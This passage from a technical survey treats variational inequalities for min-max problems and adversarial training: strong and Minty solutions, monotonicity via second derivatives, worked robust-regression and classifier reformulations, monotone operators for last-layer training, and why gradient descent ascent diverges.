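Stacking the variables has a small disadvantage, because a VI doesn't distinguish the variables that minimise from those that maximise. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities*, study unconstrained quadratic problems that are convex in one variable and concave in the other. They prove that gradient methods that treat the two blocks differently can converge faster than any that treat them alike, by a factor of about 2.6, or about 1.3 if the problems are strongly convex and strongly concave. Most standard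 VI methods treat the blocks alike, but access to the large body of existing VI theory justifies a constant-factor slowdown of this size.

### Strong and Minty solutions

Guido Stampacchia coined the name "variational inequality" in 1964, and a point that satisfies the inequality above is a strong or Stampacchia solution. A Minty solution satisfies a different condition, with F evaluated at z instead of z*:

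⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in Z

At any point z in Z, −F(z) therefore makes an angle of at most 90° with the direction towards z*. Many convergence proofs rely on this property because it means that a small step along −F(z) never heads away from the solution.

Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, separate the two assumptions that make these definitions agree:

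- If F is monotone, every strong solution is a Minty solution. Monotonicity gives ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩, and the right-hand side is non-negative at a strong solution.
- If F is continuous and Z is convex, every Minty solution is a strong solution. For any z in Z and 0 < t ≤ 1, the point v = z* + t(z − z*) also lies in Z. The Minty condition at v gives t⟨F(v), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero turns F(v) into F(z*).

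Each assumption matters. For example, F(z) = −z on the interval from −1 to 1 is continuous but not monotone. F is the derivative of −z²/2, and its strong solutions are that function's minima, at −1 and 1, and its maximum, at 0. It has no Minty solution.

For the other case, let F(z) be 1 for z ≥ 0 and −1 for z < 0, on the same interval. This is the slope of |z|, with one value picked at the kink, as software does for the hinge loss or a ReLU network. F is monotone but not continuous. The minimum z* = 0 is a Minty solution, but there is no strong solution because F is never zero and neither end point qualifies. The usual remedy is to let F take every value from −1 to 1 at the kink, which makes 0 a strong solution too.

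In a min-max problem with a differentiable f, a Minty solution is always a saddle point, even if f is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ. Setting δ = δ* in the Minty condition gives ⟨∇θ f(θ, δ*), θ − θ*⟩ ≥ 0, so the loss never falls as θ moves away from θ* in a straight line. This makes θ* a best response to δ*, and setting θ = θ* shows in the same way that δ* is a best response to θ*. Assuming that a deep network's training problem has a Minty solution is therefore at least as strong as assuming that it has a saddle point. For this reason, some convergence theorems use a weaker version of the condition.

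### Testing monotonicity with second derivatives

If f is twice differentiable, its second derivatives show whether F is monotone. Let A = ∇²θθ f, B = ∇²θδ f and C = −∇²δδ f. The Jacobian of F, its matrix of first derivatives, has four blocks:

| | Derivative in θ | Derivative in δ |
|---|---|---|
| **∇θ f** | A | B |
| **−∇δ f** | −Bᵀ | C |

For any direction v = (a, b), with a the change in the weights and b the change in the perturbations,

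vᵀJv = aᵀAa + aᵀBb − bᵀBᵀa + bᵀCb = aᵀAa + bᵀCb

The two middle terms are the same number with opposite signs, so they cancel. Equivalently, the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, contains only the blocks A and C.

To connect this with monotonicity, let v = z − z′ and integrate along the segment from z′ to z:

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ = ∫₀¹ vᵀJ(z′ + tv)v dt

If A and C have no negative eigenvalues anywhere in Z, the integral is never negative and F is monotone. Conversely, suppose F is monotone. For two points with the same δ, the monotonicity inequality involves only ∇θ f and is the standard test for convexity, so f is convex in θ. Similarly, the inequality for two points with the same θ shows that f is concave in δ. A smooth F is therefore monotone exactly when f is convex in θ for every δ and concave in δ for every θ.

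Under those conditions, every strong solution is a saddle point. A convex function lies above its tangents, so f(θ, δ*) ≥ f(θ*, δ*) + ⟨∇θ f(θ*, δ*), θ − θ*⟩, and the VI makes the last term non-negative. The argument for δ is the same with the signs reversed.

For f = θδ, A and C are both zero, and F = (δ, −θ) satisfies the monotonicity inequality with equality. F is always perpendicular to z, so the direction −F circles the solution at the origin without pointing towards it. Shugart and Altschuler show that F is strongly monotone if every eigenvalue of A and C is at least μ > 0, meaning that ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖². Adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the objective raises every eigenvalue of A by λ, and subtracting (β/2)‖δ‖² raises every eigenvalue of C by β.

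The cancellation of the cross terms depends on both sides having the same objective with the same scaling. Multiplying the attacker's part of F by n, to undo the averaging over examples, leaves the solutions of the VI unchanged, but the cross terms no longer cancel and F can stop being monotone. With a margin-maximising attacker, the two cross blocks come from different functions and generally don't cancel.

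Deep networks usually fail both parts of the test. The network with two hidden units showed this for the weights, and the PGD experiments of Mądry and colleagues showed it for the perturbations. Sedlmayer and colleagues list robust adversarial learning among the applications of VIs, but their convergence theorems assume a monotone F. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) proves convergence for a loss that is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation, so its theorem does not cover typical deep networks either.

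A problem can also be concave in the attack without being convex in the weights. *A Single-Loop Regularized Newton Method for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) tests its method on a regression with the loss e²/(1 + e²), where e is the prediction error. This loss levels off for large errors, so outliers have little influence. The attacker changes the prediction error directly, subject to a quadratic penalty, and a large enough penalty makes the problem strongly concave in the attack for every choice of weights. But the loss curves downward once |e| exceeds about 0.58, so convexity in the weights can fail even though the model is linear.

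### A robust regression with one weight

Consider a regression with a single input x = 1, target 1 and weight w. The attacker changes the input to 1 + r and pays a penalty for doing so:

f(w, r) = ½(w(1 + r) − 1)² + 0.05w² − 2r²

This is the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues with β = 4, plus a small penalty on the weight. Writing e = w(1 + r) − 1 for the prediction error, the operator is

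F(w, r) = (e(1 + r) + 0.1w, −ew + 4r)

The second derivative in w is (1 + r)² + 0.1, which is always positive. The second derivative in r is w² − 4, so f is concave in r when |w| ≤ 2. F is monotone on that range.

Restricting the weight to this range excludes no optimal weight, because the attacker can make the loss grow without bound if |w| ≥ 2 and r is unlimited.

Setting both parts of F to zero gives w ≈ 0.926 and r ≈ −0.022. Without an attacker, the best weight is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, because the weight penalty pulls w below 1. The prediction is then slightly too low, so the attacker shrinks the input to lower it further, and the defender compensates with a larger weight. At the solution, the Jacobian blocks are A ≈ 1.06, B ≈ 0.81 and C ≈ 3.14. The cross block B is nearly as large as A, but it does not affect monotonicity.

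Published test problems of this kind often have larger weight ranges than their penalties allow for:

- *Optimal Gradient Sliding and its Application to Distributed Optimization Under Similarity* (2022) uses robust linear regression with one perturbation per example, β = 0.1 and a hard limit of 0.05 on the length of each perturbation. The objective is concave in the perturbations only when ‖w‖² ≤ 0.1, or ‖w‖ ≤ 0.32.
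- *Switch and Conquer* (2023) uses robust logistic regression with a single perturbation that applies to all examples, β = 10 and weights of length up to 100. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so concavity is certain only up to ‖w‖ = 2√10, or about 6.3. The paper takes β itself as the strength of the concavity, which is too high because the logistic loss curves the other way. Its weight penalty is so strong that the solution should still lie well inside the safe range unless the features are large.
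- *Distributed Saddle-Point Problems Under Similarity* (2021) suggests shrinking both penalties in proportion to 1/√N as the number of examples N grows. With β = 1/√N and the squared loss ½e², 10,000 examples give β = 0.01, and concavity then requires ‖w‖ ≤ 0.1.

These problems may still be easy to solve in practice, but the monotone theory applies only on the smaller range.

#### Replacing the penalty with a hard bound

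If we replace the term −2r² with the constraint |r| ≤ 0.1, as in standard adversarial training, the second derivative in r becomes w², so f is convex in r, and strictly convex unless w = 0. F is therefore not monotone, however small the bound is.

The problem still has a saddle point. For weights between 0 and 1, the worst perturbation is r = −0.1, and the robust loss is ½(1 − 0.9w)² + 0.05w². Its minimum is at w = 0.9/0.91 ≈ 0.989, where r = −0.1 is the only worst perturbation. The pair (0.989, −0.1) is the only strong solution of the VI, but it isn't a Minty solution. At w = 1 and r = 0.1, F = (0.21, −0.1) and the displacement from the solution is about (0.011, 0.2), so their inner product is about −0.018. At this point, the attacker's gradient pushes r against the upper end of its range, away from the solution's value of −0.1.

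A gradient method could still reach the saddle point. Under the attack r = 0.1, the defender lowers w. Once w falls below 1/1.1, the attacker's gradient changes sign and r starts to fall. But the standard convergence theorems for monotone VIs don't apply to the problem in this form.

### A change of variables for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the hard bound is compatible with monotonicity if the attacker chooses different variables. The reformulation starts from a way of writing the logistic loss of a margin m as a maximum:

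log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = max over α in [0, 1] of { H(α) − αm }

Here H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α), and α is not the step size of PGD. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

Under a perturbation δ, the margin is y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ). The worst-case loss is therefore the maximum, over both α and δ, of

H(α) − αy(w·x + b) − αy(w·δ)

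The last term multiplies α by δ, so the expression isn't jointly concave in them. The solution is to treat the product as a variable of its own, u = αδ. The bound ‖δ‖ ≤ ε becomes ‖u‖ ≤ εα, and the full problem is

min over (w, b) of max over (αᵢ, uᵢ) of (1/n) Σᵢ [ H(αᵢ) − αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − yᵢ(w·uᵢ) ]

with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 and ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ εαᵢ for every i.

For fixed αᵢ and uᵢ, the objective is linear, and therefore convex, in the weights. For fixed weights, it is jointly concave in αᵢ and uᵢ, because it is the sum of a concave function H(αᵢ) and linear terms. The constraints describe a cone cut off at α = 1, which is convex for any norm. The operator of this problem is therefore monotone. The constraint linking αᵢ to uᵢ involves only the attacker's variables, so the feasible set is still a product of the defender's choices and the attacker's.

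The original perturbation is δᵢ = uᵢ/αᵢ. The division is safe because the best αᵢ is strictly between 0 and 1 at any finite margin. The defender's part of F is also familiar. Its w component is

−(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(αᵢxᵢ + uᵢ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ)

When each αᵢ has its best value, this is the ordinary gradient of the logistic loss on the perturbed inputs.

In the earlier two-feature example with w = (2, 1), the attack δ = (−1/4, −1/4) reduced the margin of the first point from 1.25 to 0.5. The corresponding values are α ≈ 0.378 and u ≈ (−0.094, −0.094). The three terms of the new objective are about 0.663, −0.472 and 0.283, which sum to 0.474, the logistic loss at a margin of 0.5.

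In the new variables, the midpoint of (α₁, u₁) and (α₂, u₂) corresponds to the perturbation (α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂)/(α₁ + α₂), which gives more weight to the perturbation with the larger α. If each α is optimal for its perturbation, the more damaging perturbation has the larger α and so gets more weight. In the original variables, the midpoint weights both perturbations equally, which is why the loss there can be lower than at either endpoint.

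The same method works for the hinge loss, which is the maximum of α(1 − m) over α in [0, 1]. In the one-feature game of Balcan and colleagues, exact best responses made the weight alternate between 1.25 and −2. The reformulated problem has the solution w = 0, α = 1 and u = −0.3y. This gives δ = −0.3y, the equilibrium attack that the fixed sign formula cannot produce.

The logistic version is monotone but not strongly monotone, because the objective is linear in w and u. A penalty on the weights adds strong convexity on the defender's side. Many convergence theorems require F to be Lipschitz continuous, but it isn't on the whole set, because the derivative of H is infinite at α = 0 and α = 1. If the weights are bounded, the margins are too, so the search can exclude values of α near 0 and 1.

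The change of variables relies on the classifier's score being linear in both the weights and the perturbation. For a deep network with score s(θ, x), the corresponding term is αy·s(θ, x + u/α), which is generally neither convex in θ nor concave in (α, u).

### Linear regression

Squared loss needs one more adjustment because α can now be negative. With e = w·(x + δ) − y, the loss e² is the maximum of αe − α²/4 over all real α. The constraint ‖u‖ ≤ ε|α| isn't convex, since for any u of length ε it allows the points (u, 1) and (u, −1) but not their midpoint (u, 0).

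Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, avoid this difficulty by first eliminating the perturbations. If each input may move by up to ε, the worst-case squared error is

(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖∗)²

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. The quantity in brackets is never negative, so its square is the maximum over α ≥ 0 of

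α(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖∗) − α²/4

This function is convex in w and concave in α. The convexity holds because α is nonnegative and multiplies a sum of convex functions. The attacker now chooses one number per example instead of a whole perturbation.

The rewritten problem again gives w ≈ 0.989 for the one-weight regression with |r| ≤ 0.1. The term α²/4 becomes α²/2 because that example includes a factor of ½.

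| Version of the regression | Solution | Monotone operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty −2r² | w ≈ 0.926, r ≈ −0.022 | Yes, for \|w\| ≤ 2 |
| Bound \|r\| ≤ 0.1, attacker chooses r | w ≈ 0.989, r = −0.1 | No |
| Bound \|r\| ≤ 0.1, attacker chooses α | w ≈ 0.989, α ≈ 0.110 | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same robust loss as a function of w, so monotonicity depends on how one writes the inner maximisation and not only on the robust risk. The version in the last row has kinks where the error or a weight is zero, so its operator needs subgradients there.

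Stefansson and colleagues study a more general attacker, who divides a budget among the examples. If example i receives tᵢ, the constraint is Σᵢ tᵢᵖ ≤ nεᵖ for some p ≥ 2. As p goes to infinity, every example gets its own budget ε, as in adversarial training. At p = 2, the robust risk is (RMSE + ε‖w‖∗)², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. With a suitable norm, minimising this risk is equivalent to the square-root Lasso, a standard method for fitting sparse linear models.

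For finite p, maximising over the budgets leaves the term n^(1/p)·ε‖w‖∗‖α‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This term is convex in α, but the attacker is maximising and needs a concave one. Stefansson and colleagues fix this with a second change of variables, γᵢ = αᵢ^q. The norm ‖α‖_q becomes (Σᵢ γᵢ)^(1/q), which is concave, and −αᵢ²/4 becomes −γᵢ^(2/q)/4, which is also concave because q is at most 2.

General-purpose saddle-point software can solve the resulting convex-concave problem directly. A specialised method that alternates between updating weights on the data and solving a ridge regression reached nearly the same robust risk and was faster on larger samples. The saddle-point form is therefore more useful for its generality and guarantees than for its speed.

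### Solutions without monotonicity

If F isn't monotone, a strong solution satisfies only the first-order conditions used to derive the VI. *A Unified Analysis of First-Order Methods for Smooth Games* (2020) notes that even in ordinary minimisation, where F is the gradient of f, the VI's solutions are critical points, which are guaranteed to be global minima only if f is convex. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) also describes the VI as extending a necessary condition for optimality that is sufficient when the problem is convex.

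The VI has a strong solution under weak assumptions, namely that Z is closed, bounded and convex and F is continuous. The map z → P(z − F(z)) is then continuous from Z to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which solves the VI. The VI for a network with smooth activations and bounded weights therefore always has a solution, even if the min-max problem has no saddle point.

With unbounded weights, there may be no solution, as with logistic regression on data that remain separable under attack. Arefizadeh and Nedić show that an unconstrained problem with a continuously differentiable F has a solution if ‖F(z)‖ grows without limit as ‖z‖ does and the Jacobian of F is invertible wherever F isn't zero. The second condition is hard to check for a large network.

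The earlier example f = (θ − δ)², with both variables between −1 and 1, shows that a solution of the variational inequality need not be robust. Its operator is F = (2(θ − δ), 2(θ − δ)), and the solutions are all the points with θ = δ. One of them is (1, 1), where the loss is 0. But θ = 1 is one of the two worst choices of weight, since an attacker who moves to δ = −1 raises the loss to 4. At (1, 1) the attacker is minimizing the loss, but the first-order condition still holds because a zero gradient satisfies it at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

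The robust optimum, θ = 0, also fails to solve the VI when paired with either of its two worst perturbations, δ = 1 or δ = −1. With δ held fixed, the defender would gain by moving θ towards δ. The two tied perturbations give opposite gradients at θ = 0, so neither satisfies the defender's condition on its own.

When each worst perturbation is unique and the loss meets the conditions of Danskin's theorem, this second problem does not arise, and a local minimum of the robust risk, together with its worst perturbations, solves the VI. The converse still fails, because a solution of the VI may include perturbations that are only local maxima, or not maxima at all.

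Even finding a strong solution is NP-hard in general, as *Towards Better Understanding of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) points out, so the paper's target is instead a point where ‖F(z)‖ is below a small tolerance. For a constrained problem such as adversarial training, the corresponding target is a small natural residual, meaning that a joint gradient step hardly changes the weights or the perturbations.

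## Monotone operators for the weights alone

The joint operator of the previous section combines the gradients for the weights and the perturbations. A separate line of work uses variational inequalities for ordinary training, without an adversary. It replaces the gradient of the loss with another function of the weights that is monotone even when the loss isn't convex. The theory covers a single layer, and part of it also applies to adversarial training of a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed.

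### Juditsky and Nemirovski's operator

A generalised linear model predicts the average label from a linear function of an example's features. Let η be the features, written as a row vector or, with several outputs, as a matrix (in this section η is not the learning rate). The model assumes that

E[y | η] = φ(ηθ*)

where θ* contains the true, unknown weights and φ is a known "link function". With labels 0 and 1 and the sigmoid link φ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), this is logistic regression.

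The usual way to estimate θ* is to minimise a loss. Juditsky and Nemirovski (2019), in *Signal recovery by Stochastic Optimization*, instead solve a variational inequality with the operator

F(θ) = E[ηᵀ(φ(ηθ) − y)]

which multiplies each prediction error by the features and takes the average. At the true weights the errors average to zero for every η, so F(θ*) = 0 and θ* solves the inequality.

F is monotone whenever φ is. With one output, this only requires that φ never decreases. In the difference F(θ) − F(θ′) the labels cancel, and moving ηᵀ to the other side of the inner product gives

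⟨F(θ) − F(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ = E⟨φ(ηθ) − φ(ηθ′), ηθ − ηθ′⟩ ≥ 0

Because φ is monotone, the inner product is non-negative for every η, and so its expectation is non-negative. This argument holds even if the model is wrong, but the solution is then no longer a set of true weights.

The gradient of the squared loss ½(φ(ηθ) − y)² is ηᵀφ′(ηθ)(φ(ηθ) − y), which has an extra factor φ′ compared with the operator ηᵀ(φ(ηθ) − y). With one feature η = 1, the label 1, the sigmoid link and θ = −4, the model gives the right label a probability of only 0.018. The operator is −0.98, close to its largest possible size, but the gradient of the squared loss is only −0.017 because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. The squared loss also curves downward at this point, so it isn't convex.

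With a single output, the same result is available without variational inequalities. If Φ is an antiderivative of φ, then F is the gradient of E[Φ(ηθ) − yηθ], which is convex because φ is non-decreasing. Solving the inequality is then the same as minimising a better-chosen loss, called the matching loss, which is least squares for the identity link and cross-entropy for the sigmoid. *"Generalized" generalized linear models* (Juditsky, Nemirovski and colleagues, 2023) shows that this also happens with several outputs if φ is the gradient of a convex function. The inequality adds something new only when φ is monotone but isn't the gradient of any function, as with φ(s₁, s₂) = (s₁ + s₂, s₂ − s₁).

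### How fast the weights approach the true ones

Juditsky and Nemirovski estimate θ* by taking one new example at each step, moving the weights against ηᵀ(φ(ηθ) − y) and projecting them back onto the allowed set. Their bound requires three conditions:

- The allowed weights form a closed, bounded, convex set that contains θ*.
- F is strongly monotone on this set with some modulus κ > 0.
- The mean of ‖ηᵀy‖² is at most M², whichever weights in the set are the true ones.

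With step sizes 1/(κ(t + 1)), the weights after T steps satisfy

E‖θ_T − θ*‖² ≤ 4M²/(κ²(T + 1))

The proof tracks the expected squared distance to θ*. Strong monotonicity ensures that a step of size γ multiplies this distance by at most 1 − 2κγ. Sampling noise adds at most 4γ²M². The chosen step sizes balance the two effects. If κ = 0.1 and M = 1, about 40,000 steps bring the bound down to 0.01.

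Xu, Cheng and Xie (2022), in *An alternative approach to train neural networks using monotone variational inequality*, apply the bound to the last layer of a neural network. The features η are then the outputs of the earlier layers, which they assume already have their true weights. This is a strong assumption, since most of the difficulty of deep learning is in learning those layers.

The bound is also weaker in practice than its 1/T rate suggests. Xu and colleagues take T to be the number of training iterations, but the proof requires a new example at each iteration. Repeated passes through the same data bring the weights closer to the best fit for that data, which may differ from θ*. The bound also grows as 1/κ², and the modulus κ can be very small. For a sigmoid output, κ is proportional to the smallest value of φ′, which is 0.0066 if the scores range from −5 to 5.

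Xu and colleagues' formula for κ also contains the average, over examples, of the smallest eigenvalue of ηᵀη. For a fully connected layer with one output and more than one feature, ηᵀη has rank one, so this average is zero. Juditsky and Nemirovski's condition avoids this by averaging the matrices before taking the smallest eigenvalue, which can be positive for an average of many rank-one matrices.

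The softmax function, which turns several scores into probabilities, always has κ = 0, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For this case Xu and colleagues use a different algorithm and prove a weaker bound of order 1/√T. The bound applies to a weighted average of the prediction errors over inputs, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. Requiring the weight vectors of the classes to add up to zero can restore strong monotonicity, provided the scores are bounded and the features vary enough. This constraint removes the redundancy without excluding any predictions.

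For sigmoid and softmax outputs, Xu and colleagues show that F equals the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last-layer weights. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, and the chain rule multiplies this by ηᵀ. Their method therefore makes the same last-layer updates as ordinary gradient descent in the most common kind of classifier, and the theory explains why that training works when the features are fixed.

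### Skipping derivatives in deeper layers

The algorithm does change in the hidden layers. Suppose a layer computes s = ηθ and passes on φ(s). Backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to φ(s), then multiplies it by φ′(s) and by ηᵀ. Xu and colleagues' method, stochastic variational inequality (SVI), leaves out the factor φ′(s) when it updates that layer's weights. With ReLU, φ′ is zero when a neuron is inactive, so ordinary training doesn't update the neuron on those examples, but SVI does.

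Xu and colleagues call this extension heuristic because they cannot show that the combined operator for all layers is monotone. They compared SVI with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using the same data, starting weights and learning rate for both. On data from a one-layer probit model, whose link is the cumulative normal distribution, the error in the recovered weights with 50 features was 0.485 for SVI and 0.596 for SGD. But SGD minimised the squared loss, which is non-convex for this model. Maximum likelihood would have been a stronger comparison, because the probit log-likelihood is concave.

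The table gives deeper networks' classification errors on test data. The solar and traffic tasks use graph networks, which combine data from neighbouring locations.

| Task and network | SGD | SVI |
|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking half-moons, 2 layers | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Sudden changes in solar power, 3 layers | 30.8% | 27.0% |
| Traffic anomalies, 3 layers | 37.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, after 5% of training | 64.5% | 62.3% |
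| CIFAR-10, fully connected, after all training | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet, after all training | 37.8% | 39.4% |

SVI usually learns faster at first, but the advantage often disappears. On the traffic data it had fewer errors but a higher cross-entropy loss (0.935 compared with 0.787). SVI combined with the Adam optimiser finished more than eight points less accurate than plain Adam on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small convolutional network. Batch normalisation also helped SGD more than SVI. Some of the early speed may come from larger steps, because SVI omits φ′, which is at most 1 for the usual activation functions, but keeps the same learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would test this.

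### Training one layer at a time

Combettes, Pesquet and Repetti (2022), in *A Variational Inequality Model for Learning Neural Networks*, arrive at the same operator from a different starting point. They want one layer to reproduce every training output exactly, so that R(Lₖθ) = yₖ for each example k, where Lₖθ is the layer's linear part and R its activation function. Usually no weights achieve this, so they look for weights θ in a closed convex set C such that

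⟨Σₖ ωₖLₖᵀ(R(Lₖθ) − yₖ), θ′ − θ⟩ ≥ 0 for every θ′ in C

The positive numbers ωₖ add up to 1. If some weights do fit every example, the solutions of the inequality are exactly those weights.

Instead of strong monotonicity, Combettes and colleagues use a property of most activation functions called firm nonexpansiveness:

⟨R(s) − R(s′), s − s′⟩ ≥ ‖R(s) − R(s′)‖²

This implies monotonicity and limits how fast R can change. Their algorithm processes one batch at a time and stores the latest result for each of the others. With a fixed step size, it converges to a solution if one exists and if the algorithm returns to every batch at least once within some fixed number of iterations. The guarantee covers one layer at a time, so they propose adding layers one after another or retraining only the last layer of an existing network.

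They tested the second option by retraining the last layer of a 20-layer network that denoises magnetic resonance images. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where higher is better, their method scored 0.6630 on test images, SGD 0.6627 and Adam 0.6239. The difference from SGD is negligible, but SGD depended heavily on the learning rate, while their method converged at every step size the theory allows.

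### Monotonicity in the outputs

Another approach looks for monotonicity in a network's outputs instead of its weights. The outputs z = g(θ) are complicated functions of the weights, but the operator F(z) may be simple. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, use this hidden structure in a two-part loop:

1. Compute the target outputs g(θₜ) − γF(g(θₜ)), which are one step of size γ away from the current outputs.
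2. Train the network to match these targets by reducing the surrogate loss ½‖g(θ) − target‖² with any optimiser.

The second part is an ordinary regression that only has to reduce the excess surrogate loss, the amount above the lowest attainable value, to at most α² times its starting value. D'Orazio and colleagues prove that if F is strongly monotone with modulus μ and has Lipschitz constant L, the outputs converge at a geometric rate when α < μ/L and γ is small enough. They also assume that the attainable outputs form a convex set with a solution in its relative interior. This assumption holds for linear models and for networks large enough to fit any outputs on the training data, but not for networks in general.

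Any α below 1 is enough in ordinary minimisation, but D'Orazio and colleagues show that this isn't true for variational inequalities. Their example is the game ½x² + xy − ½y², which x minimises and y maximises. Its operator is F = (x + y, y − x). If an optimiser moves against (y, −x) instead of F, its error is (x, y), whose length is 1/√2 of the length of F, so α = 1/√2. But (y, −x) is perpendicular to (x, y), so every step leads further from the solution at the origin. Here μ = 1 and L = √2, so α equals the theorem's limit, μ/L.

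Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove convergence for games between two neural networks, each with one hidden layer. The objective must be strongly convex in the first network's outputs and strongly concave in the second's, with a bilinear term connecting them. If the networks are wide enough, alternating gradient steps from random starting weights converge to a saddle point with high probability. The required width is proportional to n³/d for n examples with d inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, n³/d is about 40 billion.

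Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention adversarial training as a motivation, but their theorems don't cover it. In those theorems, the players control separate networks, or the inputs to separate networks with fixed random weights. In adversarial training, the weights and the perturbation both affect the same scores. Cross-entropy is convex in those scores, so the attacker maximises a convex function, whereas hidden convex-concave structure requires a concave one.

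The theorems and main experiments in the other works don't include worst-case input perturbations either. Combettes and colleagues add Gaussian noise to images. Xu and colleagues randomly add and delete graph connections and bound the effect of small errors in the graph, but they don't train against the worst-case graph. D'Orazio and colleagues run experiments on small games and on value prediction in reinforcement learning.

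### Adversarial training of the last layer

The single-layer theory does extend to worst-case perturbations if only the last layer is trainable. Let h(x) be the features that the fixed earlier layers compute from input x, and let θₖ be the last-layer weight vector for class k. The cross-entropy loss of a softmax classifier on a perturbed input is

L(θ, x + δ, y) = log Σₖ exp(θₖ·h(x + δ)) − θ_y·h(x + δ)

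For each fixed δ, the scores are linear in θ. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in the scores, and the last term is linear, so L is convex in θ. The maximum of L over δ is therefore also convex in θ, and so is the average of these maxima over examples, which is the robust risk ρ(θ) on the training data. The function h can be any deep network, because the argument does not depend on how h varies with δ.

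A convex function can have kinks, so the operator uses subgradients. The set of all subgradients at θ is the subdifferential ∂ρ(θ). If u is in ∂ρ(θ) and u′ is in ∂ρ(θ′), then

ρ(θ′) ≥ ρ(θ) + ⟨u, θ′ − θ⟩

ρ(θ) ≥ ρ(θ′) + ⟨u′, θ − θ′⟩

Adding the two inequalities gives ⟨u − u′, θ − θ′⟩ ≥ 0, so the subdifferential is monotone. To find a subgradient, take any worst perturbation δᵢ* for each example and average the loss gradients there. The part for class k is

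(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ) h(xᵢ + δᵢ*)

where pᵢₖ is the probability that the classifier gives class k on the perturbed input, and yᵢₖ is 1 if k is the right class and 0 otherwise. This is Juditsky and Nemirovski's operator at the perturbed features. Although the perturbations change with the weights, the operator remains monotone because they maximise the same loss that the weights minimise. An attack that maximises the margin instead, such as BETA, can break this property when there are more than two classes.

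The recovery bound needs a different target, because the robust weights usually differ from the true ones. In the earlier one-feature regression with ε = 0.2, the robust operator is about 0.06 instead of zero at log 3, the weight that ordinary training gives. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² makes the operator strongly monotone with modulus λ, even with softmax. If each step uses a random training example and the sampled subgradients have length at most G, the proof of the recovery bound gives

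E‖θ_T − θ̂‖² ≤ G²/(λ²(T + 1))

where θ̂ minimises the penalised robust risk on the training set and the step sizes are 1/(λ(t + 1)). Repeated use of the same examples is allowed here, because θ̂ is defined by the training set.

### When the search misses the worst perturbation

These results require an exact inner maximisation. Freezing the earlier layers doesn't make that easier, because h is still a deep network and PGD can still stop at a local maximum.

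Monotonicity can fail when the search for the worst attack misses it. Suppose a two-class model has one weight θ, the correct label is +1, and the attacker can set the single feature to either 1 or 0.5. For positive θ, the worst choice is 0.5. If the search finds it at θ = 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is −0.189. If the search misses it at θ = 1.2 and returns 1, the gradient is −0.231. The gradient decreases as the weight increases, so the operator is not monotone.

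The size of the failure depends on how much loss the search misses. If the average loss it finds is always within τ of the true maximum, the resulting gradient û satisfies

ρ(θ′) ≥ ρ(θ) − τ + ⟨û, θ′ − θ⟩

If we add the same inequality with θ and θ′ exchanged, we get ⟨û − û′, θ − θ′⟩ ≥ −2τ. With bounded gradients and suitably shrinking steps, training can still bring the robust risk to within about τ of its minimum, but PGD gives no upper bound on τ.

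Monotonicity also doesn't prove that the attacker's search is good. If the attacker chooses the best perturbation from a fixed list for each example, the risk is still a maximum of convex functions, so its subdifferential is monotone. Training then reliably solves the problem for that list, but a perturbation outside the list may cause a much higher loss.

Even with an exact search, the fixed features limit what the last layer can achieve. If allowed perturbations can give two inputs with different labels the same features, no choice of last-layer weights can classify both perturbed inputs correctly. Avoiding such overlaps may require training the earlier layers too, which generally makes the problem non-convex again.

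## Algorithms for monotone variational inequalities and their convergence rates

Monotonicity alone does not make gradient steps converge. Take the earlier game f = θδ, often written f = xy, and let both variables be any real numbers. The operator F = (δ, −θ) is monotone and the only solution is (0, 0). Gradient descent ascent (GDA) with step size γ moves both variables at once:

θ ← θ − γδ, δ ← δ + γθ

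The cross terms cancel in the new squared distance to the solution:

(θ − γδ)² + (δ + γθ)² = (1 + γ²)(θ² + δ²)

With γ = 0.5, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by √1.25, or about 1.118, so after ten steps the pair is about three times as far away as at the start. A smaller step only slows this growth. Shugart and Altschuler note in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) that no schedule of step sizes makes the method converge if both players use the same one. If θ moves first and δ responds to the new θ, the pair stays at a bounded distance but circles the solution forever.

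Extragradient uses the GDA step only as a trial. At the trial point (θ − γδ, δ + γθ), the operator is (δ + γθ, −θ + γδ). The method goes back to the starting point and takes its real step with that value:

θ ← (1 − γ²)θ − γδ, δ ← (1 − γ²)δ + γθ

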